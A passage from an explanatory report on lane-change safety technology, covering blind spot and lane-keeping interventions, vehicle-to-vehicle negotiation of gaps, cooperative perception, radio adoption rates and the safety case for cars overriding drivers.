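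This result is compatible with the one from PARTS. Drifting out of the lane accounts for about a fifth of the crashes in Wang's data, so preventing 5 percent of those crashes would reduce the total by about 1 percent, too little to show up clearly in claims for one make of car. The claims data suggest that lane keeping makes little difference to how often an ordinary owner crashes. It could still reduce deaths, which are much more common in crashes where a car leaves its lane.

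To measure the effect of blind spot intervention, researchers would need to compare cars that have both warning and intervention with similar cars that have only the warning. Otherwise they would credit intervention for crashes that the warning prevented. If intervention reduced lane-change crashes by a further 5 percent, they would need roughly 6,000 such crashes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. GM's first study had only 561 such crashes among cars with the long-range warning. A pooled dataset like the one from PARTS might be large enough, if police reports allowed researchers to identify the car that changed lanes.

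### When the wheel moves unexpectedly

Carmakers differ widely on how strongly a car should steer. Kelly Funkhouser, then head of connected and automated vehicle testing at Consumer Reports, observed that some lane-keeping systems are barely noticeable while others can take control of the wheel. A weak correction is easy to override but may not turn the car in time. A strong one leaves more margin in real danger but also moves the car further in response to a false alarm.

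Owners rate steering features a little lower than warnings. In Consumer Reports surveys, 74 percent of respondents were satisfied with lane keeping and 82 percent with blind spot warning. The gap was wider for crash avoidance, with 35 percent saying lane keeping had helped them avoid a crash and 60 percent saying the same of blind spot warning. The crash answers depend on what drivers believe would have happened without the system, and a blind spot lamp lights up far more often than a crash is likely.

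Satisfaction surveys do not measure how drivers handle the wheel in the first second of an unexpected intervention. A driver might let the wheel turn, hold it to keep the car on its path, or pull against it. Even false alerts visibly startled or confused some drivers in the Safety Pilot, and a moving wheel also steers the car. An experiment would need drivers who do not expect the intervention, because those who do can prepare for it. It would also need both real and false interventions, because resisting a real one is harmful while resisting a false one is necessary.

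The distance a false intervention moves the car sideways grows with the square of the driver's response time. Suppose the intervention pushes the car sideways with an acceleration a, and the driver does nothing for t seconds and then steers back equally hard. The car moves ½at² before she responds and another ½at² before its sideways motion stops, a total of at². The 1.9-metre car in the earlier example has 0.85 metres of room on each side.

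| Sideways acceleration | Driver responds after 0.5 s | Driver responds after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.13 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0.25 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2 m |

If the driver responds within half a second, the car stays in its lane in every case. If the response takes a full second, the two stronger interventions carry the car over the line. A driver already holding the wheel would reduce the movement from the start, and a well-designed system should stop pushing before the car reaches the far line, though a faulty one might not.

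The driver may also have to fight an intervention when the system has correctly detected another car. Suppose she is travelling at 30 m/s, a ladder falls onto the road 60 metres ahead, and she swerves toward a lane where another car is alongside. Grazing that car might be better than hitting the ladder, or she may have seen that the other driver is already moving over. She has 2 seconds before she reaches the ladder, and if she spends half a second overcoming the system's steering, the car travels 15 of the 60 metres before it starts to turn.

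## Asking the other car to make room

A connected car can tell an approaching car about a planned lane change and ask it to slow down, instead of overriding its own driver. A driver can also ask for room with a turn signal, but the driver behind may miss it, and it does not show when the car will move.

### Informing a driver and asking an automated car

If the approaching car has a human driver, the message appears on a display and the driver decides whether to slow down, so the ego vehicle has to wait and see what the driver does. If the approaching car is automated, its software can check whether it has room to brake, send a reply and then slow by an agreed amount. The ego vehicle can plan around that reply.

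ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) distinguishes between vehicles that announce a plan (intent sharing) and vehicles that seek an agreement, in which case the other car may accept, refuse or propose an alternative. The study also describes "prescriptive" messages for cases such as police operations and emergency rescue. Only senders with special permission could use these messages, and the receiving vehicle would still check them before acting. An ordinary car that wants to change lanes can therefore only ask another car to brake.

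### How two cars agree

Vehicles exchange these plans, requests and replies in manoeuvre coordination messages. The US standard is SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, built a version for automated cars that works as follows:

1. **Intention:** Every vehicle broadcasts its planned path for the next few seconds, at least once a second.
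2. **Choice of partner:** The ego vehicle finds the car that would be directly behind it in the new lane. It checks whether the lane change would work if that car slowed gently, with neither car having to brake harder than 3 m/s².
3. **Request:** The ego vehicle sends a request every 100 milliseconds for up to a second.
4. **Reply:** The other car accepts, or refuses by continuing to broadcast its original plan.
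5. **Execution:** The ego vehicle confirms the agreement. The other car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, then holds its new speed. The ego vehicle moves over only when the gap is large enough.
6. **End:** Both cars return to normal driving when the lane change is complete or the time limit expires. The whole process can take up to 8 seconds.

The ego vehicle can also cancel if it no longer has a reason to change lanes, and the other car then stops making room. In simulations, this halved the average time vehicles spent in failed negotiations.

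Molina-Masegosa and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing intentions on a simulated motorway with 15 or 25 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. When vehicles predicted each other's paths from their current speeds, they completed 57 percent of negotiated lane changes in the lighter traffic and 41 percent in the heavier. When they shared their intentions, they completed 85 and 79 percent. The results with shared intentions are close to a best case, because the simulation gave vehicles almost exact knowledge of their neighbours' plans. When a lane change failed, the ego vehicle had run out of time or changed its plan, not crashed.

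The simulation also allowed only one negotiation at a time within 500 metres, to prevent negotiations from interfering with each other. At the higher density, about 75 vehicles travelling the same way would be within 500 metres of a negotiating car, and none of them could start another negotiation. A practical system would have to handle several requests at once.

### If a message is lost

A safe design treats silence as a refusal. In *Negotiation of Cooperative Maneuvers for Automated Vehicles*, Heß, Lattarulo and Pérez use two messages, a request from one car and a commitment from the other. If the commitment is lost, the other car may make room for a requesting car that hasn't received its agreement. That wastes time, but the requesting car never treats the other car as having agreed when it hasn't.

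Sending the request up to ten times makes up for most random losses, but not for a truck that blocks the signal every time. In separate work, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues found that the rules limiting transmissions on a busy channel can also significantly affect coordination.

The other car might agree to make room but then brake too little, or its driver might take over. In ETSI's lane-change example, the ego vehicle therefore uses its own sensors to confirm the gap before moving. If a van blocks those sensors, the ego vehicle may have to wait even after the other car has agreed.

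### Finding the right car to ask

A request to make room is useful only if it reaches a car in the target lane. *Enabling a Cooperative Driver Messenger System for Lane Change Assistance Application* (Shah, Shahram and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that informs human drivers. When a driver signals, the system finds the nearest car behind them in the target lane and sends a message to appear on that car's display.

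The system uses the ego vehicle's path history to identify which lane a car behind is in on bends. Measuring from a straight line would fail at long range because, on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car 200 metres back in the same lane would appear about 20 metres to one side, more than five lanes away.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on about four minutes of recordings from a curved section of Interstate 275 in Michigan. Two cars travelled at about 30 m/s, 200 to 300 metres apart in adjacent lanes. The system identified the following car correctly every time. But that car was always in the target lane, so the test could not show how often the system would pick a car outside that lane.

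In simulations with 23 vehicles on an eight-sided track, path history gave fewer wrong identifications than sideways distance alone. The messages also led to larger gaps after lane changes, especially when the cars started within 100 metres of each other. But the researchers programmed the receiving car to slow by 3 m/s whenever it got a message, so the result shows that slowing down creates space, not that a human driver would read the message and respond. All the simulated cars had radios, and the study did not test lost messages.

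If the nearest car is travelling too fast to make room gently, the ego vehicle can let it pass and ask the next one. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) found that when simulated vehicles had this choice, 20 to 30 percent of agreements involved the second car back. The share of agreements that succeeded stayed about the same.

### Will drivers agree?

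Kelsch and colleagues developed their lane-change assistant for dense traffic within the European research project D3CoS. *Wer macht mir die Lücke auf?* (2014), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the center's "Gap Assist" function, which helps two vehicles cooperate.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich also developed a lane-change assistant within D3CoS. In an early experiment, 36 percent of drivers made room without the assistant and 88 percent with it. *Carrot and stick* (Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether drivers would still agree when they were in a hurry.

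The 39 participants used a driving simulator. A car in the right lane was travelling at 33 m/s and catching up with a truck at 22 m/s. The car asked another in the left lane, travelling at 36 m/s, to let it in. If the left-lane driver accepted, the automation opened the gap. Making room delayed that driver by about 1 second and saved the other driver 11 to 17 seconds.

Under time pressure, drivers accepted 67 percent of requests. Acceptance rose to 86 percent when the display showed whether each driver had cooperated before, and to 87 percent when the driver who made room earned points from the one who asked. Drivers seem willing to help, but the car asking for room cannot rely on it. The participants had no real traffic behind them, and might have been more reluctant to slow down if they had.

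### Test drives with real cars

Heß and colleagues tested their two-message system with a Renault Twizy and a Volkswagen Passat, both automated, on a proving ground in Braunschweig. The cars started at 6 m/s (22 km/h), with the Passat 9 metres behind. The Twizy moved into the left lane. The Passat accelerated in the right lane, where an obstacle blocked the road ahead, and sent a request to move left in front of the Twizy.

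The Passat requested a moving section of the left lane for 3 seconds, starting an average of 5.8 seconds after the request. The Twizy replied after an average of 0.47 seconds and braked at up to 2.5 m/s² to make room. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the Passat completed its lane change within 8.5 seconds of the request. All ten runs were similar, and the Twizy accepted every request.

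These tests show that cars with different software can negotiate a lane change. But the Passat's top speed was only 8 m/s, and both cars used differential GPS, which is more accurate than ordinary satellite positioning. They also had a shared map and few other vehicles to consider. On a motorway, the cars would need much more space, and an error in speed or position would have more serious consequences.

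*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes a newer prototype that uses ETSI's manoeuvre coordination messages, whose standard was still in development. The prototype car has a Level 3 motorway system, which drives the car under certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. When a neighbouring car sent a message announcing a planned cut-in, the prototype slowed to open a gap. The two cars negotiated successfully in real time on a proving ground.

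*Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (Nichting, Lobig and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests of these messages between real vehicles with different automation software, and describes the results as a proof of concept. None of these trials measured whether negotiation prevents crashes.

### Why planning ahead matters

Gentle braking opens a gap slowly. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and one brakes at 2 m/s² for a second, the gap between them grows by 1 metre in that second and by 2 metres in each second after that. It takes 3 seconds to gain 5 metres and 8 seconds to gain 15.

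A car approaching fast also has to slow to the ego vehicle's speed. The table assumes that the approaching car takes half a second to accept the request, then brakes at 2 m/s² until the speeds match. The table includes no safety margin.

| Closing speed | Time until speeds match | Distance the approaching car gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 s | 9 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.5 s | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.5 s | 110 m |
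| 30 m/s | 15.5 s | 240 m |

In NHTSA's 65 mph warning test, the approaching car is 44 metres behind the ego vehicle when the ego driver signals. If the approaching car were automated and received a request at that moment, it could slow to the ego vehicle's speed with about 19 metres to spare. If a human driver instead reacted one second after the ego vehicle reached the lane line, braking at 3 m/s² would leave about 1 metre. An early request can therefore make the lane change safer and allow gentler braking.

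A human driver would take longer to read the message and decide. If that took 2 seconds, the remaining gap would be about 6 metres. Zimmermann and colleagues cite research suggesting that a passing driver needs 8 to 14 seconds to anticipate and respond properly to a car entering the lane.

A sudden lane change leaves the other car too little time to make room. In the NHTSA example, the wheels reach the line 2.3 seconds after the signal. If a car alongside takes half a second to reply, it has 1.8 seconds left and would drop back only 2.6 metres, less than its own length. If the driver doesn't signal, the system has at most 1.3 seconds, and the other car would drop back about 0.6 metres. Harder braking would help, but it would endanger the traffic behind.

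In *FORESEE*, by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, simulated cars that relied on local information started looking for a gap only when they reached a blocked lane or the queue behind it. Cars that learned about the traffic ahead by radio could plan some lane changes and move over earlier, which would also give them more time to ask for room.

### Risk to the cars behind

Asking another car to brake transfers some of the risk to that car and the cars behind it. If the next driver brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the reduction in speed multiplied by the delay. With a one-second delay, the gap shrinks by 2 metres if the first car slows by 2 m/s, and by 20 metres if it slows by 20 m/s. In the second case, a driver following 15 metres behind would have to react sooner or brake harder to avoid a collision.

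The design by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues checks how hard the two negotiating cars would have to brake, but not how hard the vehicles behind them would, and those vehicles have not agreed to anything. A yielding car could use its rear sensors and refuse if a vehicle is following too closely. Heß and colleagues require a car to verify that it can remain safe before it commits.

Connected followers could also receive advance notice, while an unconnected follower would see only the brake lights. In simulations from *LAST-V2X* (2026), a car relayed a warning about hard braking to a third car that could not see the vehicle ahead. This gave the third car 2 extra seconds of warning, and it avoided a collision in all ten runs.

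A request to make room can reduce risk if the ego driver is going to move over anyway, because without it the car behind will probably have to brake later and harder. But if the ego driver could easily wait, the request causes unnecessary braking. A system should therefore send one only when the benefit justifies slowing other traffic.

### Pushy drivers

Drivers could exploit a system that always makes room. In the simulator study, the driver who asked gained at least 11 times as much time as the other driver lost, so drivers had a strong incentive to ask often. Heß and colleagues handle competing requests first come, first served, which also rewards drivers who ask early.

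A request to make room may fail because the other car has the right to refuse. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) limits how much a car gives way to vehicles from a blocked lane, and its passengers would probably choose that limit. Zimmermann and colleagues tried deducting points from drivers for each lane change, as well as showing drivers' past behaviour. When past behaviour was shown, drivers accepted 97 percent of requests from people marked as cooperative.

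A reputation system would be harder to run on public roads, because connected vehicles change their identifiers to protect privacy. Linking a driver's record across those changes could also make the car easier to track. ETSI's study suggests that vehicles attach a cost or benefit to each proposed path, but carmakers would use their own formulas. A car could send a value that overstates its need for the gap, and the receiving car would have little way to check it.

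### Cars that cannot answer

Negotiation fails if the approaching car has no suitable radio and software. In another simulation from *LAST-V2X*, two connected cars on crossing paths avoided each other in all ten runs, with the later one giving way. Equipping only one of them brought no benefit when the other sent no messages. The share of cars with this equipment therefore limits how often a driver can negotiate for room.

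As a fallback, the ego vehicle treats an unequipped car like one that rejected its request to make room. It predicts the car's path, then either waits for it to pass or requests space from a connected car further back. An unequipped car may still move into the gap the connected car opens, so the ego vehicle has to check the space again before it moves over.

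## How much sharing helps, and how many cars must take part

The benefit of sharing depends on how much more safely a car drives when it receives other cars' data, and on how often an equipped car is in the right place to send it.

### Why better detection need not mean fewer crashes

Most studies of shared data count how many objects a car detects, so a detector can score higher by finding parked cars that the driver would never have hit.

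Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with the collision rates of a simulated car. Average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with collision rate, ignoring the sign, so it explained about 49 percent (0.70 squared) of the differences in collision rate. A score that also penalised detectors for placing objects too far away explained about 86 percent.

They then scored detectors on recordings from an intersection near Munich, where a car received data from roadside sensors. The safety-weighted score in the table gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car.

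| Sensors | Ordinary score, car alone | Ordinary score, with sharing | Safety-weighted, car alone | Safety-weighted, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 28.6 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | 61.9 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

With lidar alone, sharing added 10.5 points to the ordinary score but only 0.7 to the safety-weighted one, because the shared view tended to place objects slightly too far away. With cameras and lidar together, most of the gain remained in the safety-weighted score.

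Driving can also get safer while detection gets slightly worse. Liao and colleagues retrained a model that plans a path directly from sensor data, adding a penalty for errors on the near side of objects. In a test without data sharing between vehicles, its overall detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the collision rate of its planned paths fell 30 percent, from 0.111 percent to 0.078 percent.

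### Tests in which shared data changed the driving

Qu and colleagues tested their object-list system in two Toyota Sienna minivans. One sent its detections to the other, which ran the same planning software with and without that data. The tests covered turns and crossings at intersections, some with a blocked view.

| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to a predicted collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
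| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Distance to the predicted conflict area | 2.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |

The improvement is large, but these figures measure caution, not crashes. The planner sets its top speed according to the nearest conflict on its list, so an extra object can lower that speed but never raise it. Qu and colleagues do not report how often the minivan slowed unnecessarily or how many runs they made. The planner can also change lanes, but no test included a fast car approaching from behind.

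A US demonstration ended in a collision when the researchers switched sharing off. Yang, Taherpour and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, set up a crosswalk on a straight road about 30 metres long. Large boxes hid a dummy pedestrian from an approaching self-driving research car. A camera on a pole could see behind the boxes, and a roadside radio sent the dummy's position to the car. The researchers describe three cases:

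- The dummy stood in plain view, and the car stopped without shared data.
- The dummy came out from behind the boxes, and the car stopped because the roadside unit had warned it.
- The dummy came out in the same way without a warning, and the car detected it too late and hit it.

The report describes one run of each case and does not give the car's speed. It shows that shared data can prevent a collision, but not how often. The data came from a fixed camera, so the result did not depend on another car being in the right place. Even a well-placed camera can miss pedestrians. In separate field tests by Yang and colleagues, cameras detected 84 percent of pedestrians alone and 90 percent when combined with lidar.

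iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) safety study* found no such benefit. An automated car stopped for a hidden pedestrian at traffic lights both with and without radio messages. The two results may differ because the cars behave differently near a blocked view. A car that already slows down wherever someone could step out gains less from a message that someone is there.

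iMOVE Australia makes a similar point about its own results, which it calls interim. A newer standard, IEEE 2846, lists the minimum assumptions an automated car should make about other road users. The study did not use these assumptions, and if it had, the connected car's advantages would probably have shrunk or disappeared.

The Australian study also had a roadworks test, which is the closest of these tests to a lane change. The car received a message that its lane was closed ahead. It moved over earlier and succeeded far more often, but the likelihood of crashes and near-crashes did not change. The message included nothing about vehicles in the next lane, so it helped the car plan its lane change but did not show whether the gap was free.

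### The chance that someone can report the hazard

Status messages can help in an encounter between two cars only if both have radios. If a share p of cars have radios, distributed at random, the probability that both cars have one is p². With radios in 10 percent of cars, status messages can help in only 1 percent of encounters.

A driver who already has a radio gets better odds, because only the other car's radio is still in question. Status messages reveal the hazard to her with probability p, or 10 percent. Object lists raise the odds further. Suppose three other cars nearby can all detect the hazard. She receives a report if at least one of those three, or the hazardous car itself, has a radio:

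- chance of a report = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

When 10 percent of cars are equipped, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The last column of the table multiplies the result by p to account for drivers who have no radio.

| Equipped share | Both cars in a random pair | Equipped driver, status messages | Equipped driver, three witnesses | Any driver, three witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 19% | 0.9% |
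| 10% | 1% | 10% | 34% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 6% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 94% | 47% |
| 75% | 56% | 75% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 99.99% | 90% |

If cars send only status messages, 90 percent of them need radios for an equipped driver to learn of nine hazards in ten. If they also share lists of the objects their sensors detect, 44 percent is enough when three other cars can see each hazard, and 68 percent is enough on a quiet road where only one can.

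These formulas assume that whether one car has a radio is unrelated to whether the next one does, but equipped cars cluster by make, age and region. If 20 percent of cars have radios on half of all roads and none do on the other half, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance that both cars in a pair have radios is 2 percent instead of 1. All of that benefit goes to drivers on the roads with equipped cars.

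A witness also needs a clear view. If each of the three has a 50 percent chance of detecting the hazard, an equipped driver's chance of a report at a 10 percent share falls from 34 to 23 percent. If the equipped cars are instead split evenly between two incompatible radios, the useful share is 5 percent and the chance of a report is 19 percent.

### Hidden-vehicle risk in recorded traffic

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used drone recordings of intersections in four Chinese cities. They also used recordings from Waymo, the US self-driving car company, of a T-junction, a forked road, an ordinary road and a merging lane. For every moment, they calculated which road users were hidden from each other, assuming that sensors reach 75 metres.

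Their measure adds up risk for as long as a road user stays hidden. The risk is zero while the other party can see it. Otherwise, at each moment, it is:

- P = k × Δv / d², up to a maximum of 1

Here Δv is the relative speed and d is the distance. The factor k is largest when the two predicted paths overlap within the next 0.6 seconds and smallest when the road users are moving apart. Wang and colleagues sum P over each continuous period in which a road user is hidden, then keep the highest total for that road user. They report it in milliseconds, so a total of 100 is equivalent to a tenth of a second at maximum risk. Totals above 200 count as high.

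This captures both a brief, close encounter and a long spell in someone's blind zone. It is less suited to a fast car catching up from behind. If a hidden car approaches in a straight line at constant speed, from distance d₀ to distance d₁, and k stays the same, the total is k(1/d₁ − 1/d₀). The closing speed cancels out because a faster car adds more risk each moment but for less time. A car more than 75 metres away also adds nothing, even though the simple gap formula gives a required gap of 87 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s.

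The next table shows how much risk remained for the worst-affected tenth of road users, compared with no sharing. It covers encounters between vehicles, and every vehicle had sensors with an all-round view.

| Location | 25% equipped | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lane | 88% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 25% |
| Ordinary road | 89% | 75% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Tianjin intersection | 85% | 65% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
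| Changchun intersection | 92% | 82% | 64% | 42% | 1% |

Across all 12 comparisons, including those with pedestrians and cyclists, equipping a quarter of vehicles removed only 7 to 15 percent of the risk, and equipping half removed 18 to 35 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that 75 to 90 percent of vehicles must be equipped for a substantial benefit, with a higher share needed in dense traffic such as Changchun's.

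The simple formula gives a larger benefit, 17 percent when a quarter of cars take part and 47 percent when half do. One likely reason is that the risk measure counts only each road user's worst hidden encounter. If sharing reveals three hidden cars but not the most dangerous one, the score doesn't improve.

In the merging lane, a quarter of the risk remains even when every vehicle takes part. Wang and colleagues explain that some vehicles were hidden from all the others. But each vehicle would have a radio to broadcast its own position, so the others wouldn't need to see it. Vehicles in the model apparently share only what their sensors detect, so the model probably understates the benefit of a real system that also sends status messages.

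Other assumptions have the opposite effect, such as that messages arrive instantly, that none are lost, and that vehicles pass them on to others further away. The evidence on lane changes is also thin. The drone recordings contain no lane changes, and the Waymo recordings provide only 200 frames per location. At ten frames a second, the merging-lane row is based on 20 seconds of traffic.

### If every car could receive

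Sharing helps less when few cars are equipped, largely because both the sender and the receiver need equipment. Wang and colleagues therefore tried having some cars broadcast what they detect while all the others can receive it. This removes the extra factor of p from the simple formula. If a quarter of cars transmit, a random driver's chance of receiving a report rises from 17 to 68 percent.

In the simulation of vehicles at the Tianjin intersection, cars without transmitters had only a 120-degree view ahead. The table gives the average risk for the worst-affected tenth.

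| Share that transmits | Only those cars receive | Every car receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 ms | 124 ms |
| 25% | 104 ms | 18 ms |
| 50% | 59 ms | 4 ms |
| 75% | 43 ms | 0.3 ms |

When every car had a receiver, sharing helped more with 25 percent of cars transmitting than it did with 75 percent transmitting when not every car had one. This remained true in all nine variations of the risk weights, safety margin and prediction time that the researchers tested.

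Wang and colleagues call the receiving cars "non-connected", but each would still need a receiver, a display and a way to work out its own position. The model also sets the risk to zero as soon as a car receives the information. That may be reasonable for an automated car, but human drivers miss or ignore many warnings.

### What the national estimates count

In 2014 NHTSA projected that V2V warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and 1,083 deaths a year in the US. According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Promotes Two Connected-Car Technologies to Prevent Crashes* (2014), the projection covers only two warnings. One is against turning left in front of an oncoming vehicle and the other is against entering an intersection when a collision is likely, so the projection doesn't cover lane changes.

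The projection comes from *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, NHTSA's assessment of the technology (Harding, Powell and colleagues, 2014). The researchers left out the lane-change warning because they had too little data to judge how well it worked. They estimated that the warning might address 458,506 crashes a year, with 295 deaths. That count excludes crashes involving motorcycles, heavy vehicles or alcohol.

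The projection covers only two warnings, and it is based on simulations rather than crash records. In a driving simulator, 144 people approached an intersection where a stopped truck hid a crossing car, and half of them received a warning. Another 96 people made left turns. Harding and colleagues put the drivers' reactions into a computer model of thousands of conflicts and estimated that the intersection warning would prevent 41 to 55 percent of the crashes it targets.

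Published estimates of the crashes and deaths prevented vary widely. NHTSA gave 400,000 to 600,000 crashes and 780 to 1,080 deaths with the whole fleet equipped, while Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Outlines Progress, Hurdles for Connected Car Rules* gave 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and 49 to 1,083 deaths. The share of cars equipped appears to explain the difference. In the slowest scenario that Harding and colleagues considered, only a quarter of new cars ever get radios, so two random cars can communicate 6.25 percent of the time (0.25²). That percentage of NHTSA's lower figures is 25,000 crashes and 49 deaths, which matches the lower figures in the Gardner article.

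The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for lane changes. If every car had a radio and V2V warnings worked as well as on-board ones, they would prevent 14 percent of the 458,506 crashes, or about 64,000 a year. With 25 percent of cars equipped, status messages alone would prevent about 4,000, and with 10 percent, about 640. A car's own radar could also prevent many of these crashes, so radio would add less than these figures suggest.

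A later estimate does include lane changes, but only by trucks and buses. Guglielmi, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of Safety Benefits for Heavy-Vehicle Crash Warning Applications*, calculated that V2V warnings could prevent 5,353 to 9,490 of 24,333 such crashes a year, or 22 to 39 percent. The two figures come from different data sources. The calculation uses this formula:

- effectiveness = 1 − exposure ratio × prevention ratio

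The exposure ratio compares how often drivers get into a dangerous situation with and without the warning. The prevention ratio compares how often that situation ends in a crash. If a warning made the situation 20 percent less frequent and a crash in that situation 25 percent less likely, the ratios would be 0.8 and 0.75, and the warning's effectiveness would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40 percent.

Guglielmi and colleagues assume that every heavy vehicle has the warning, every other vehicle transmits, the truck driver reacts correctly, and the other vehicle holds its course. If only 10 percent of the other vehicles transmitted, the number of crashes prevented would fall to roughly 540 to 950 a year.

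The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Risk Analysis Using Crash and Near-Crash Data Finds a 26 Percent Reduction* reports that the likelihood of a crash with severe injuries is 26 percent lower in a connected car. It summarises a study of 68 crashes and near-crashes, which researchers picked from recordings of more than 5.5 million trips by 3,542 drivers. They chose events in which V2V might help more than a system that needs a clear view, then reconstructed each event on a computer and calculated what each system would have done.

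The connected system gave an average of 0.45 seconds more notice. With braking alone, it would have avoided 90 percent of the crashes, compared with 75 percent for the other system. Nobody drove a car with either system for the comparison, and the researchers had selected the events to suit V2V. The 26 percent therefore does not apply to crashes in general. It also does not measure how well a driver would abandon a lane change, because the reconstruction tested braking.

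Liao and colleagues offer a third kind of estimate, for collisions at a single busy intersection. They start with 10.95 a year among human drivers, assume that automated cars halve this to 5.48, and calculate that cooperative perception would lower it to 2.67. They get the last figure by converting a 7.5-point gain in the safety-weighted detection score into 2.81 fewer collisions. This assumes a straight-line relationship, whose slope they set using the random year-to-year variation in collisions. That variation would exist even if every car had the same detector, so it is a poor guide to how many collisions a better detector would prevent. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

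### Radio rules and equipped cars

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages US airwaves, is moving vehicles from Wi-Fi-based DSRC radios to the cellular-based family it calls C-V2X. The FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2024) sets the technical rules. According to the FCC (2025), roadside DSRC units must stop transmitting by December 14, 2026, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to apply for new licences only for roadside units that use C-V2X.

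The change ends uncertainty about which radio to build for the US, but it makes older equipment obsolete. Fitzgerald and Harper, in *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*, note that the FCC will not compensate licence holders for the cost of switching. The FCC has also confined vehicle radio to the upper 30 MHz of a 75 MHz band, enough for three of the channels described earlier.

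NHTSA proposed in January 2017 to require V2V radios in new cars, and withdrew the proposal in 2023. It originally argued that a requirement was needed because no carmaker has a reason to go first, since a car with a radio gains nothing if no other car has one. NHTSA estimated the cost at $341 to $350 per vehicle in 2020, according to Automotive Fleet. If 1 percent of cars had radios, the buyer would get a status message from one hazardous car in a hundred.

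Europe has not settled on one radio technology. In 2019 EU governments rejected rules that would have favoured the Wi-Fi-based ITS-G5. Volkswagen still made ITS-G5 standard on the Golf it launched that year, and used it for alerts about hazards such as broken-down vehicles. In 2022 Euro NCAP, which publishes Europe's best-known car safety ratings, included V2X in its plans for future ratings.

China chose the cellular-based family early, reserving 20 MHz for LTE-V2X in 2018. The 2024 edition of its C-NCAP safety rating added V2X scenarios, including one in which an obstruction hides a crossing car. The rating therefore rewards carmakers for handling a hidden vehicle, though at an intersection rather than in the next lane.

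Even a popular feature spreads slowly through the fleet. If new cars replace 6 percent of the fleet each year and a third of them have compatible radios, the equipped share rises by about 2 percentage points a year and takes five years to reach 10 percent. Adding radios to existing cars would be quicker. In their fastest scenario, Harding and colleagues assumed that owners would add about 30 million radios over five years. These additions and faster installation of the warnings in new cars brought most of the benefit forward by two to three years.

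## The safety case for and against overriding the driver

More radios would reveal more hidden vehicles, but a warning leaves the decision to the driver. If the car steers or brakes to override the driver, its mistakes matter more than a mistaken warning would. Engineers justify such a function with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The arguments for and against blind spot intervention depend on several claims, some much better supported than others.

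### The case for overriding

The case for intervention rests on four claims:

1. Some drivers move toward an occupied lane and will not correct the mistake in time, even if the car warns them.
2. The car can detect a vehicle that the driver has not seen.
3. The car can turn itself back before the two vehicles touch.
4. If the car is wrong, a brief correction that the driver can override does little harm.

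Crash records partly support the claim about drivers, since on-board warnings prevent only about 14 percent of lane-change crashes. But in some of the remaining crashes, the sensors never detected the other car, so an intervention based on the same sensors would have failed too.

A driver who is asleep or ill cannot respond to any warning. A brief correction returns the car to its lane, but the car will soon drift again, so this driver needs a system that keeps it in its lane and brings it to a stop. The case for a brief correction is stronger when the driver is distracted and can take over a second later.

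Cars detect vehicles that drivers miss, especially ones alongside. Radio extends detection to vehicles that are far away or hidden. But if a van hides a motorcycle from both the driver and the car's sensors, the car can rely only on another vehicle's report.

Early systems often failed to return the car to its lane. When NHTSA ran its intervention tests on ten cars from model years 2019 and 2020, none reliably avoided a car travelling alongside at the same speed. Four passed the test in which the other car approached from behind. The 2026 Tesla Model Y has since passed every intervention test, so a system can make this correction, at least when nobody is holding the wheel.

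The claim that a mistaken correction does little harm has the least evidence. The crash studies of lane keeping do not separately identify crashes caused by false corrections. A gentle half-second push is probably harmless on an empty, dry road, but it could cause a collision if a truck is close on the other side and the driver is slow to respond.

### The case against overriding

The case against rests on three claims:

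1. The driver may be avoiding something that the car has not detected.
2. False interventions cause harm.
3. Drivers may rely on the system and check less carefully, or switch it off.

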